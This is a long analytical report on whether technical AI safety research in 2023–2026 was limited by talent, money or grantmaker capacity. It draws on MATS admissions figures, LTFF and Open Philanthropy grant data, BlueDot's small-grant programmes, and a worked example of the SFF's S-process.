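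In September 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started Apollo Research, guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure covers people who could make a meaningful contribution within a month of being hired. The higher figure also includes people who would need up to half a year, with decent mentoring.

He based this on seven kinds of observation:

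- applicants to Apollo who he thought could contribute within three months
- people MATS had rejected who could probably have contributed
- people who had failed to get into two training programmes at Redwood Research, although he thought they were good enough
- people whom Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and the Alignment Research Center had turned down, and whom he thought somebody should clearly hire
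- MATS graduates who seemed employable but were struggling to find full-time work
- well-qualified people in other machine learning jobs who wanted to move into safety and could not find an opening
- conversations with employers who were turning good people away because they lacked money or time to mentor them

Hobbhahn gave no figures for any of these, partly because some of the information was confidential. He wrote that he had no solid methodology and would love someone to do the estimate properly. He also warned that he was biased, since someone who has just founded an organisation believes there was a gap to fill. However, he had access to real applications, unlike most people arguing about the question.

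His observations overlap, as the funders' separate shortfalls do. Redwood, Anthropic and MATS could all have rejected the same person, and Apollo might then have hired that person.

He also didn't define a "place", and the number of people without one depends heavily on the definition. If he meant every technical job in a field of 380 people, a ratio of 2 implies that another 380 capable people had no place, and a ratio of 20 implies more than 7,000. If he meant only the jobs open at the time, and there were 50 of them, the same ratios imply 50 and 950. Hobbhahn's guess is therefore better evidence that employers were rejecting good applicants than of how many good applicants there were.

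### How many did MATS turn away?

MATS provides firmer evidence because it published its numbers. In summer 2023 it accepted 69 of 461 applicants (15 per cent) for a month of remote training. Sixty went on to the main research phase, where they worked with 15 mentors.

Even if every MATS applicant had been capable, there would have been only 6.7 capable people for each of the 69 places. The top of Hobbhahn's range, a ratio of 20, therefore has to include people who had not applied. It is reasonable to count them. He thought many machine learning engineers would join an established safety organisation but would not risk independent research, especially if they had families. A ratio of 2 would mean that MATS rejected 69 capable people and 323 others, which is plausible, though nobody outside the programme can check it.

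MATS acknowledged that it could not accept every good candidate, and that it would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admit a weak one. Mentors later rated their enthusiasm for a participant continuing the research at 7 out of 10 or higher in 94 per cent of cases, which also suggests that the bar was high. If the programme had already run out of strong applicants, more mentors would presumably have been disappointed.

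However, acceptance rates varied by mentor, from zero to 31 per cent, and one mentor took nobody because no applicant met the mentor's standard. So a programme could have too many good applicants in one line of research and none in another.

Both money and mentor time limited the number of places. MATS called mentor time its main bottleneck but also wrote that its budget had capped the number of participants that summer. Its managers had to decide which mentors should get another participant, and some mentors may have been willing to take more than they got. When applications opened for the following winter, MATS still described itself as "funding constrained" and asked for donations to support more people.

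MATS was short of mentors and, by its own account, of money too. In his funding overview, McAleese concluded from the same admissions figures that it must have had enough money, because it had plenty of talented applicants and cost less than $1 million. He argued that the shortage was of people able to mentor or to start such a programme.

### A shortage of ideas, or of supervisors?

Hobbhahn wanted people to start more organisations to employ the talent he saw going to waste. Some critics thought this would not help, because the field lacked good research agendas (programmes of related questions that a team can spend years on) and people able to lead them. They expected that additional researchers would therefore have nothing useful to do.

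He accepted that more great agendas would lead to more organisations. But he thought people could learn to lead research by trying, and said he knew many who could already direct a team of three to ten, even if they made mistakes at first. In the meantime, a new group could repeat other people's experiments, extend existing agendas, or ask established organisations for projects they had no time to do. This is a fair answer about training junior researchers, but it is less convincing about the value of their work, since a field can use only so many replications.

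The shortage of mentors is harder to dismiss. Hobbhahn agreed that it was a huge bottleneck, but replied that every senior researcher was once junior, that some fairly new people already had management experience from other jobs, and that many of the best potential mentors were at large companies where they had little reason to take on newcomers. New organisations would give more people a chance to learn to mentor. But all this takes time, and the top of his range assumes that the mentoring is already available. An organisation with no supervisor to spare cannot yet use someone who would need six months with a good supervisor before contributing.

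Later interviews with employers support the critics on this point. In 2024 MATS spoke to 31 people in the field for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. It sorted researchers into "Connectors", who create new agendas, "Iterators", who run experiments within existing ones, and "Amplifiers", who manage and communicate. The large companies wanted experienced Iterators to get through their backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff also wanted Iterators, preferably with some experience, while those with 10 to 30 staff gave priority to Amplifiers.

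At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Even organisations with money were extremely selective, because each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell. These organisations looked for people who could work independently from the start, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. The interviewees also expected that within two to five years AI systems would reduce demand for junior people who mainly carry out other people's ideas.

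This was a summary of impressions rather than a statistical survey, and it came from a programme that trains researchers. Still, MATS had no obvious interest in reporting that employers were reluctant to hire beginners. The summary also fits what MATS experienced in 2023, though MATS has since become selective about mentors as well. It accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. By then MATS was limited by how many mentors it could support and by its preference for research it thought most likely to reduce the risk, not just by a lack of volunteers.

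### Do only a few researchers matter?

Some people thought the rejections did little harm because a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value. They thought these researchers already had jobs, and that adding hundreds of merely good ones would make little difference. MATS partly agreed. It designed its difficult application process around the belief that a few participants would account for most of its impact, and one team member found it plausible that the top one to five in a cohort produced most of it.

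Hobbhahn had four replies. A field of 100 to 500 people was probably too small for the problem, even if few of them mattered. It is hard to tell in advance who the exceptional people will be, and they get more done with a team around them. The argument is also no reason to stop at the current size, because a few people would still produce most of the value in a field of 10,000 or a million.

His second reply has the best evidence. MATS (2026) compared what it had known about applicants with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three recent cohorts, the information in the applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. Scores on a commercial coding test helped predict who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings of their work.

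These results probably understate how useful the applications were, because mentors rated only the people who got in. A test that screens out hopeless candidates can look useless among those who remain. But the dispute is about capable people near the cut-off, and choosing among them seems to have involved a lot of luck. If so, some exceptional people were probably rejected. That gives critics who think only the top few matter a reason to want more places, unless those places would take supervision away from people already known to be outstanding.

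### One more researcher, or the salary?

80,000 Hours continued to argue that talent was probably scarcer than money. Donors can increase funding quickly, but training a researcher takes years, and training one who can lead others takes longer. One counterargument is that the shortage of trained people may itself result from a lack of money for training. A programme that turns away good applicants because of its budget will produce fewer experienced researchers a few years later.

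As a test, McAleese suggested asking whether the field would gain more from one extra talented person or from that person's salary, say $100,000. If good candidates are waiting, the money is worth more, because an employer can use it to hire one immediately. Otherwise, the money will sit unspent, and the person is worth more.

In 2023, whether another researcher would have been more useful than the money for a salary depended on the person. MATS was already turning away good beginners while its budget limited its places, so the money would have been more useful than one more beginner. An extra mentor could have made room for several people, since each mentor supervised four participants on average, provided that MATS could also pay for those participants. Few people were able to mentor, and a salary of $100,000 would not have persuaded many of them to leave a company that paid several times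 as much.

The field could therefore be short of both money for junior researchers and senior talent. McAleese reached a similar view, but added leadership as a third constraint. In his view, more money would pay for training, more good researchers would attract funding, and better leaders would create organisations able to use both. His test is still useful, but only when the person applying it specifies which kind of researcher is available.

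### What happened to the people who got in?

Getting into MATS did not guarantee a lasting place. Hobbhahn hoped that at least half of its participants would one day find jobs straight after the programme, but wrote that the field was far from this. According to one reply, fewer than half of the summer 2023 group had received grants for independent research. Another reader doubted that this was bad, since independent research is very difficult for someone so junior.

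MATS ran a further phase for people who wanted to continue their projects, and accepted 25 of the 33 who applied. Its criteria included whether an applicant had already won a grant elsewhere, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, so a funder's decision on a grant could also affect whether MATS accepted the applicant.

Outcomes look better in the longer run. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* is based on a 2024 survey answered by 72 people, 46 per cent of those who had taken part in the first four programmes. Several had started new research organisations. Three said they worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), although one of them combined this with alignment work at Anthropic. MATS has since reported that 80 per cent of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety.

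A survey from late 2025 gives even higher figures for the summer 2023 group, but only ten of the 60 answered. Of those ten, nine reported an affiliation with an AI safety organisation and nine had received funding since the programme. MATS (2026) warned that successful former participants were more likely to reply. The job categories must overlap, because eight of the ten are also listed under frontier AI companies.

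These surveys suggest that most people who had a MATS place in 2023 eventually found work in the field, though some had to wait. This gives some support to Hobbhahn, who had judged many of them employable when nobody was hiring them. But the surveys did not include the 392 applicants whom MATS rejected, and their outcomes would test his estimate better. Some of them may have entered the field by another route.

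Most participants had other options. When asked what they would have done that summer without MATS, 41 per cent mentioned working at a technology company and half mentioned independent research (they could choose more than one answer). One participant would have been helping with capabilities research. Hobbhahn had argued that funding such people took very little away from the field, because many would otherwise contribute nothing to safety or would join capabilities teams. These answers show that joining a capabilities team was a real possibility, but also that many participants would have kept working on alignment or preparing for it.

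### How good is good enough?

Competition for places has grown since then. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, 15 per cent in summer 2023 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 per cent. The number of applicants had grown nearly fivefold in three years, while the number of places had not quite doubled. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post from 2026, describes a similar excess of applicants across the field's fellowships and courses.

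More applicants do not necessarily mean more capable people without a place, because one person can apply to several programmes and AI has made applications much quicker to write. Mentors' average ratings of the people MATS accepted also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from its sixth programme to its ninth. Either tougher competition had not produced noticeably better participants, or mentors had raised their expectations as competition increased.

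MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) lets readers see how much the surplus depends on which applicants count as qualified.

| Whom to count as qualified | People | For each offer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 2,203 | 17.5 |
| Those who passed a basic screening by a language model | 1,991 | 15.8 |
| Those whose scores let them apply to particular mentors | 804 | 6.4 |
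| Those whom at least one mentor's team considered further, for instance with an interview or a work test | 519 | 4.1 |
| Those whom at least one mentor's team put on its final list | 189 | 1.5 |

For the same applicants and places, the ratio ranges from 1.5 to 17.5 people per offer depending on how "capable" is defined, which is nearly as wide as Hobbhahn's range. The top two rows are far too generous, since the first screening removed only people who were clearly unsuitable. The bottom row is probably too strict, because a mentor with two places has little reason to rank ten people. Reasonable definitions fall between these and give perhaps two to six people per offer. These figures are from 2026 and include policy as well as technical research, so they can't be applied to 2023. They do show that a ratio near the bottom of Hobbhahn's range doesn't require unusual assumptions.

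Employers' standards are harder to determine. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 series of interviews, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single job and that a hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who seemed qualified to go further. Yet some jobs stayed open for months, and one organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly when they tried the work. Most of the applicants interviewed were experienced people from fields such as policy and operations, so this is only indirect evidence about alignment researchers.

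Employers in 2025 described a qualified person as someone who can do useful research with very little supervision, and there may never have been many such people without a job. Hobbhahn's lower figure uses a looser standard, a useful contribution within a month, and his higher figure allows six months and a mentor. MATS uses a different standard, admitting applicants who are among the best for one of its mentors. The evidence for 2023 best supports a surplus of people who needed some guidance but would soon have been useful. There may well have been dozens of them at MATS alone, but nobody has a sound figure for the whole field.

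## Why did independent and early-career researchers find it hardest to get support?

Researchers whom MATS or an employer turned down in 2023 could still ask a funder for a personal grant. These grants were small by funders' standards, but the funder still had to read each proposal, contact referees, check for conflicts of interest and arrange the payment. Some of that work takes about as long for a $10,000 grant as for a $1 million one, so funders with little staff time had a reason to favour large grants to organisations.

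### The cost of assessing a small grant

A reply to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* compared the AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy and the LTFF made in 2022. The last two rows below add an illustration of how much money a grantmaker would move per hour if every grant took 20 hours to assess.

| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | $1.3 million | $38,000 |
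| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |
| Money moved per hour, average grant | $65,000 | $1,900 |
| Money moved per hour, median grant | $11,950 | $950 |

On these assumptions, a grantmaker could give away $1.3 million in 20 hours as a single grant, but would need 680 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work, to give it away as 34 grants of $38,000. The difference between the median grants is smaller because a few very large grants pull up Open Philanthropy's average.

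The reply's author was guessing that large and small grants take similar effort, and large ones probably get more scrutiny. If Open Philanthropy spent 100 hours on each grant and the LTFF spent five, Open Philanthropy's average grant would distribute $13,000 per hour of assessment and the LTFF's $7,600, but the LTFF's median grant would distribute more per hour than Open Philanthropy's. The argument therefore works only if assessment time grows much more slowly than grant size. EA Funds' account of the LTFF's closure in 2026 provides some support for this. In it, Caleb Parikh wrote that many of the LTFF's unusual grants, including some to individuals, had taken disproportionate time.

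According to the reply, a well-known organisation such as Redwood might find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the LTFF. This is plausible, but testing it would require Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate, which the reply did not include. Money moved per hour is also a poor measure of what a grantmaker achieves, since a small grant can do more good per dollar than a large one.

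A large funder can save time by paying an intermediary to decide on small grants. Open Philanthropy did this when it supported the LTFF. A grant to MATS saves time in a similar way, because the funder assesses one programme and the mentors then choose dozens of researchers. But people who fit no programme have to compete for money from a few small funds.

According to EA Funds, many institutional funders still did not make grants of around $25,000 in 2026, although a first grant of that size often determines whether a pilot project happens. Open Philanthropy did fund some individuals. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes a grant in early 2020 that let Cecil Abungu move from constitutional law to AI governance. The programme supported graduate study, unpaid internships and independent study, so it suited people entering the field better than those who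 wanted to make a living from independent research.

### Applicants whom nobody knew

Another person who replied to Wentworth thought that being known to grantmakers mattered more than being an organisation. The person who made the comparison partly agreed, but pointed out that organisations tend to be better known because they publish more, market themselves and run events. Someone else objected that an organisation needs money before it can exist. People who are already well known are more likely to start one, while unknown people have a better chance of funding if they ask for a small personal grant.

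A beginner typically has few publications, no earlier grant and perhaps no referee whom the grantmaker trusts. The grantmaker can investigate further or reject the application, and the LTFF's part-time managers had little time to investigate.

One rejection could also make the next application harder. New funders see a disproportionate number of projects that other funders have already rejected, a problem known as adverse selection. Suppose 40 of 100 projects are good, and one fund accepts 32 of the good ones and 12 of the weak ones. Only 8 of the 56 rejected projects, or 14 per cent, are good, so the next funder should be more sceptical of them than of the original 100.

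A shortage of money weakens this effect. If the fund could afford only half as many grants, 16 good and 6 weak, then 24 of the 78 rejected projects would be good, or 31 per cent. A rejection in 2023 was therefore weaker evidence against an applicant than a rejection in 2021. But a new funder often didn't know that an applicant had been rejected, let alone why.

Linch warned new donors about this problem in August 2023. Linch's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) gives anonymised cases, most of them from his work at the fund:

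- An academic proposed what sounded like a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that it was already common there.
- A proposal was full of buzzwords and had several endorsements, but the managers could not see how it differed from work that makes AI more capable.
- An applicant had produced nothing with an earlier grant, not even negative results, and had not explained why.
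- An applicant's results from an earlier grant were mediocre. Linch thought this might be the most common reason on his list.
- An investigation found serious concerns about an applicant's character, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data.

Some donors told another manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, but more slowly. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

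These cases don't show how often each problem occurred, because Linch chose them partly for their interest and changed details to protect the applicants. He wrote that most rejections happened because the fund did not expect enough benefit for the money. He also included a case where he had been too cautious. While he was investigating some minor concerns about an applicant, another grantmaker funded the person, apparently without the same checks. He later became reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true.

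The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a private channel where grantmakers could ask one another about applicants. Parikh said that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes for about a year, but that data protection made this hard for most applications. A commenter called Yellow objected that one person's opinion, especially an acquaintance's, could spread without the applicant ever hearing it. This would harm beginners most, because they have few other people to vouch for them. Linch agreed that some things should stay private, such as a project abandoned because of a family tragedy. But he thought funders should pass on an expert's view that an applicant's supposedly new work was standard, because others could easily miss this.

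Adverse selection is probably a smaller problem for personal grants than for large ones. Fewer funders will have seen a $10,000 project, and one person can usually do less damage than an organisation. Austin Chen of Manifund thought checking with other funders was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 but could take too much time for smaller ones. Manifund had consulted the LTFF or Lightspeed on only two of about 20 grants.

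### The risk of funding someone with no supervisor

Chen compared this kind of grantmaking to investing in startups, where one enormous success can pay for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that an investor can lose only the investment, whereas a grant can make things worse, for example if the recipient publishes dangerous information or campaigns so aggressively that people turn against the cause.

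Chen answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects:

| Great successes | Harmful projects | Projects with no effect | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worth +1,000 | 4 worth −100 each | 95 | +600 |
| 2 worth +1,000 each | 3 worth −1,000 each | 95 | −1,000 |

Funding everything in the first set would be worthwhile, but the second would need careful screening. Chen's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unpromising at first. His own company, Manifold, had failed to get into a well-known start-up programme before it received a grant from Alexander. This is a single success recalled by its founder, so it is weak evidence about the typical applicant.

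Funders take less risk with an organisation, because a manager can stop a bad project and colleagues can question a publication before it goes out. An independent researcher may have nobody to do either, so the funder has to judge the person's discretion in advance, which is hardest with a stranger.

Having several funders makes a harmful project more likely to get funded, but also an excellent project that looks strange. If ten funders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving the harmful project, the chance that at least one will do so is about 65 per cent. If each likewise has a 10 per cent chance of recognising the excellent project, it has the same chance of finding a supporter. Linch raised both considerations and did not know how to balance them. Most technical alignment proposals from beginners seem more likely to produce nothing than to do serious harm, so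 for them the chance of funding an excellent project probably deserves more weight.

### Why a shortage hit training first

A grant to learn alignment research has little value unless somebody later pays for the research. Suppose a training grant has an even chance of producing a capable researcher, who then has an 80 per cent chance of finding a job or another grant, so the overall chance of success is 40 per cent. If a funding shortage cuts that 80 per cent to 30, the overall chance falls to 15 per cent, even though the applicant is just as able. This fits Wentworth's doubts about training grants in 2023.

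The LTFF's fictional examples fit this only roughly. Linch and Parikh put a $40,000 grant for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research for six months, with further training, in the last tier they would fund. But they put a $7,500 grant for a physics doctoral student's four-month move into AI safety in the second tier, well above the bar. A small grant to a promising beginner could evidently still compete with research grants.

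Someone who did not get a training grant could not always join a programme immediately. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) notes that programmes for newcomers run once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly. By October 2026, many of the coming winter's programmes had stopped accepting applications. Missing a deadline could mean waiting half a year. EA Funds acknowledges that people who can't get money in time may take a doctoral place or a safer job instead.

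### Living from one grant to the next

Linch and Parikh's examples include stipends for four, six, nine and twelve months. A researcher on a six-month grant who expects to wait two months for the next decision has to apply with only four months' work to show. In 2023 one LTFF applicant was still waiting after four months. A researcher who allowed for a wait that long would have to reapply after two months, before most projects have any results. One reader of the examples asked how people avoid gaps between grants and whether they ask for enough money.

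First-hand accounts from these researchers are scattered and anecdotal. In an undated forum comment that probably describes the years before the shortage, one researcher wrote that a first grant was quite easy to get, but that after a year or two the only obvious next step was a job at a large AI company. The researcher thought funders were wrong to support only individual projects on the assumption that people can leave their work for a year and then return to it. Someone might need another year just to learn the subject, the researcher argued, and by then the old career might be gone.

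Grants are also worth less than salaries of the same size. If a $70,000 grant has to cover the taxes, insurance and pension contributions that an employer would pay, at about 30 per cent of salary, it is worth about as much as a $54,000 salary. One of the LTFF's fictional examples, for a research manager with a repetitive strain injury, includes an allowance for physical therapy, which most employees would expect insurance or sick leave to help with.

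All this favours people with savings and no dependants. Wentworth waited about a year for his first grant. Hobbhahn had seen people with families or established careers avoid the risk. He had also found women less willing than men to do independent research, though he stressed that his evidence was anecdotal.

Grants could also make a career change much easier. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a start-up, received three to six months' support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to move into technical AI safety. He switched plans when SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, offered him an internship, which led to a full-time job. He estimated that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, used her grant for a master's degree and went on to test AI models for the British government. Coefficient Giving chose these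 stories to publicise its programme, so they don't show how often grants lead to such results.

A personal grant can also end for reasons unrelated to the research, and an independent researcher has no employer to keep paying a salary when it does. According to Manifund, the SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to Wentworth in October 2026, citing public statements it found objectionable. He had already received an earlier, faster grant through the SFF, but the donors would not pay the rest of the new one.

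### Were the funders right to be cautious?

Many proposals were weak, and even the better rejected ones were often of debatable value. In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund listed some of its most promising recent rejections. One was a $25,000 project to improve a chess-playing language model, partly by making its play less aggressive. The applicant had worked as a machine learning engineer and also planned to write an article on AI safety. A reasonable grantmaker could doubt that this was among the best uses of scarce money.

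Figures from 2026 suggest that weak applications remain common. A new programme run through Manifund, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for its first $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, or 16 per cent, and screened out 143. But the programme funded only 33 projects, averaging about $30,000 each, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. These figures include organisations as well as individuals.

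There are good reasons to expect less from someone working alone, who has no colleague to notice early on that an experiment can't answer its question, or to suggest an easier one. Hobbhahn, who wanted far more places for newcomers, still called independent research a temporary solution for a small group. By late 2024 the LTFF's managers were planning to fund fewer beginners and more people who were mid-career or already had some training.

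One person replying to Wentworth suggested pairing independent researchers with professors, who could mentor them and apply for grants that are closed to individuals. Someone objected that professors with time to mentor would presumably just take on more doctoral students, and that spending university grants involves a lot of bureaucracy.

For most beginners, a job or a good programme was probably the better choice if they could get one, but MATS rejected most applicants. Although programmes prepared people better for independent research, participants still needed an income afterwards and often sought the same small grants. By late 2024, more than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the LTFF, and many of their applications were competitive.

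A high failure rate also doesn't prove these grants were a mistake. EA Funds expects most grants from its Transformative AI Fund to produce little or nothing, and counts on a few great successes to justify the rest. Smith and Cunningham's early work on sparse autoencoders, which the LTFF funded, is a strong candidate for such a success. Funders haven't published the comparison that would settle the matter, between beginners who received grants and similar people who joined programmes or were refused both.

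### Does the field need outsiders?

People who want more money for independent research often argue that AI companies have too much influence over the study of their own products. The companies employ many of the field's researchers, and anyone hoping for a job at one may hesitate to criticise it. Some donors also have investments in AI companies or friends who run them. Researchers funded from elsewhere can more easily dispute a company's safety claims or pursue ideas its managers dislike.

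This is a good reason to fund research outside the companies, but it doesn't show that people should work alone. A university group or a nonprofit can be just as independent of the companies and can also provide supervision. Many people on short grants have to please their funders every few months and are looking for permanent jobs, often at those same companies, so they may be no freer to criticise than anyone else.

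Personal grants are most useful for ideas that no existing group wants to pursue, and for experienced people who don't need much supervision. Someone who has shown good judgement can use one to start work without first finding colleagues and setting up an organisation. The case for a personal grant is much weaker for a beginner who would learn more in a team.

### Small grants in late 2026

On 4 September 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, handed its career development and transition programme to BlueDot Impact, along with a grant to support it. BlueDot began in 2022 by running courses on AI safety and only started making grants on a large scale in 2026. The two organisations had been reviewing applications together since May. BlueDot decides faster, but its terms are narrower in several ways.

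| | Coefficient's programme before the move | BlueDot's Career Transition Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Usual time to a decision | Six weeks | About two weeks |
| Master's degrees and doctorates | Yes | Generally no |
| Part-time study | Sometimes | No |
| Countries | Any | All but 23, which include India and China |
| Duties during the grant | Report other income | Weekly updates and regular meetings |

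The new terms come from BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000, and the average so far is about $63,000. BlueDot's weekly updates give beginners some of the supervision that independent researchers usually lack. But the agreement does not make the recipient an employee, and a recipient who finds a full-time job has to return any unspent money.

People who need less can apply for a Rapid Grant. These began as small reimbursements for people taking or teaching BlueDot Impact's courses, and BlueDot's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* ruled out most payments for an applicant's own time. In 2026, *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants* announced that BlueDot had raised the limit to $10,000 and extended the grants to events and community-building. The limit is now $20,000, and the money can cover time and living costs. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* says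 the application takes about 15 minutes and a decision about five days.

By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200, according to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*. At 20 hours each, assessing them would have taken more than 27,000 hours, or nearly 14 people working full-time for a year, but BlueDot had only six employees in the spring. It has evidently made small grants practical by checking each one much less thoroughly, though it is too early to know how this has affected their quality.

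Several other funders accept applications from individuals, according to Manifund:

| Funder | Usual amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–150,000 | Always open; decisions in six to eight weeks, currently slower |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | Applicants post a public proposal and hope that a donor or regrantor supports it |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | $25,000–150,000 | Always open; decisions in about a week |
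| GTR AI Safety Fund, in Berlin | Not published | Always open; a proposal of one to three pages and a first response within 21 days |
| Lightcone Commons | Not published | Applications at any time, considered in rounds |

The SFF also has about 40 people who can each approve faster "Speculation Grants" from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers up to $500,000 for a career change. That could make a move affordable for someone senior, but people can apply only by email.

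Some new support doesn't help with living costs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for running experiments on the AI company's Tinker service. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has committed $5 million to safety research but gives its awards only to institutions in the United States and Britain.

Competition is still intense in some areas. A fund for research on corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg described several months of mostly unsuccessful applications for AI safety positions. That is one person's experience, and fellowships are harder to get than a few thousand dollars from BlueDot. A beginner in late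 2026 can get money within a week to try a project, but an average Rapid Grant would cover only about two weeks at the MATS stipend rate.

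## Was the limit money, or the number of people who could give it out?

In late summer 2023, the LTFF was asking the public for money. Open Philanthropy, which was far richer, was looking for staff because it had more proposals worth considering than time to investigate them.

That September, Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety, responded to claims that funding had become very tight. She wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and that she saw many projects it would be excited to fund. But she was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, and she had no team.

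She had started in November 2022 and spent her first few months on applicants affected by the collapse of FTX, most of them academics. After that, existing grants, renewals and referrals from advisers took up much of her time. She chose not to invite open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them. New research organisations were especially difficult to fund. In Open Philanthropy's experience, giving young founders their first money often led to complications that academic grants avoided, and nobody senior had had time to settle a policy on it. She warned readers that anyone who started an organisation because of her post might not find it easy to get money.

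### How one person came to cover the field

Open Philanthropy used to have more people doing this work. By 2020 or 2021 it had a team of three, led by Nick Beckstead, plus half of Asya Bergal's time. All three left in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones until Cotra took over, according to her October recruitment post, *New roles on my team* (Ajeya, 2023).

| Open Philanthropy team, October 2023 | People |
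|---|---|
| Capacity building (training and recruiting people for the field) | 8 |
| AI governance and policy | 5 |
| Biosecurity | 5 |
| Technical AI safety | 2 |

The technical team's second member had joined the week before. Cotra had not had time to get to know academics who might work on safety. She also thought a proper team would check what its large grants had achieved, and hers was far from able to do that.

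Ajeya estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought this could "pretty readily double or more" with more staff. The $25 million is close to half of Open Philanthropy's known AI grants for 2023, which is consistent with the mix of grants in its records.

However, she noted that these totals were considerably larger than in the several years before, when more people had worked on technical grants. So the number of staff did not determine how much money went out. One renewal for a large laboratory can be worth several million dollars, and a lone grantmaker can manage a few of those. Having few staff hurts slower work, such as investigating an applicant nobody knows.

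A reader asked Cotra why she had not started hiring six months or a year earlier. She replied that the FTX cases had kept her too busy until about January, and that she had then run a small private search and found her one colleague. Hiring takes time from people who are already too busy, so a staff shortage can last for a while even at a funder that can afford the salaries.

### Why the money did not simply move

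Suppose a large funder has $50 million for the year and one grantmaker, who can investigate 25 grants of $1 million each. The funder spends $25 million, leaving $25 million unspent. A small fund has enough managers to read its applications and finds $6 million of good work, but has only $4 million. If the large funder gave the small fund $2 million, the small fund could pay for all the good work it found, and the large funder would still have $23 million unspent.

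If Cotra was right that her grants could double, a lack of staff was holding back about $25 million a year. The LTFF's funding shortfall was about a third of that, at $4.1 million over six months, or about $8 million a year.

Open Philanthropy did send the LTFF money, but only up to the limit of its matching offer, and it was trying to make the fund less dependent on its support. It had also just raised its standard for grants, and it could not easily check whether hundreds of small grants chosen by someone else would meet that standard. Assessing an intermediary takes staff time too. And since Karnofsky planned to spread the capital over decades, money left unspent in 2023 was still available later. Delay therefore hurt Open Philanthropy much less than it hurt a researcher whose savings were running out.

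Open Philanthropy was short of people to judge grants, while Manifund had people offering to judge them but no money for them to give away. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* described a waiting list of qualified regrantors, with about one strong new candidate a week, and Manifund wanted to give each of them a budget of $50,000 to $400,000. However, Open Philanthropy may not have considered these regrantors qualified to be grantmakers.

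### The S-process with two evaluators

Tallinn had found a way to give away tens of millions of dollars without a permanent staff of grantmakers. In each round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, the donors choose four to twelve part-time recommenders, according to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The six recommenders in the first round of 2023 directed an average of $3.4 million each.

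The software combines how much the evaluators value each additional dollar. Suppose a donor has $300,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben. For each of three projects, they both rate the value of each successive $50,000 from 0 to 10.

| Project | Ana's ratings (1st, 2nd, 3rd $50,000) | Ben's ratings (1st, 2nd, 3rd $50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 3 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Training course | 6, 5, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
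| Unusual theory project | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 1 |

The software gives each of them half the money and makes them take turns. At each turn, $50,000 goes wherever that evaluator thinks it would do the most good, given what the projects already have:

1. Ana funds the laboratory (10).
2. Ben funds the theory project (9).
3. Ana gives the laboratory a second $50,000 (8).
4. Ben gives the theory project a second $50,000 (6).
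5. Ana funds the training course (6), which she now prefers to a third payment for the laboratory (3).
6. Ben gives the laboratory its third $50,000 (4).

The laboratory receives $150,000, the theory project $100,000 and the course $50,000. If a committee had averaged the two sets of ratings, the course would have received $100,000 and the theory project $50,000, because Ana thinks the theory project is worthless.

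If the donor trusts Ana more, he can still change the result by giving her $200,000 to allocate and Ben $100,000. Ben then loses his last turn, Ana uses her extra one on the course, and all three projects get $100,000. The real software works in much smaller steps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that when the recommenders meet to compare their numbers, they vote on what to discuss so they can spend their limited time on the disagreements they think matter most.

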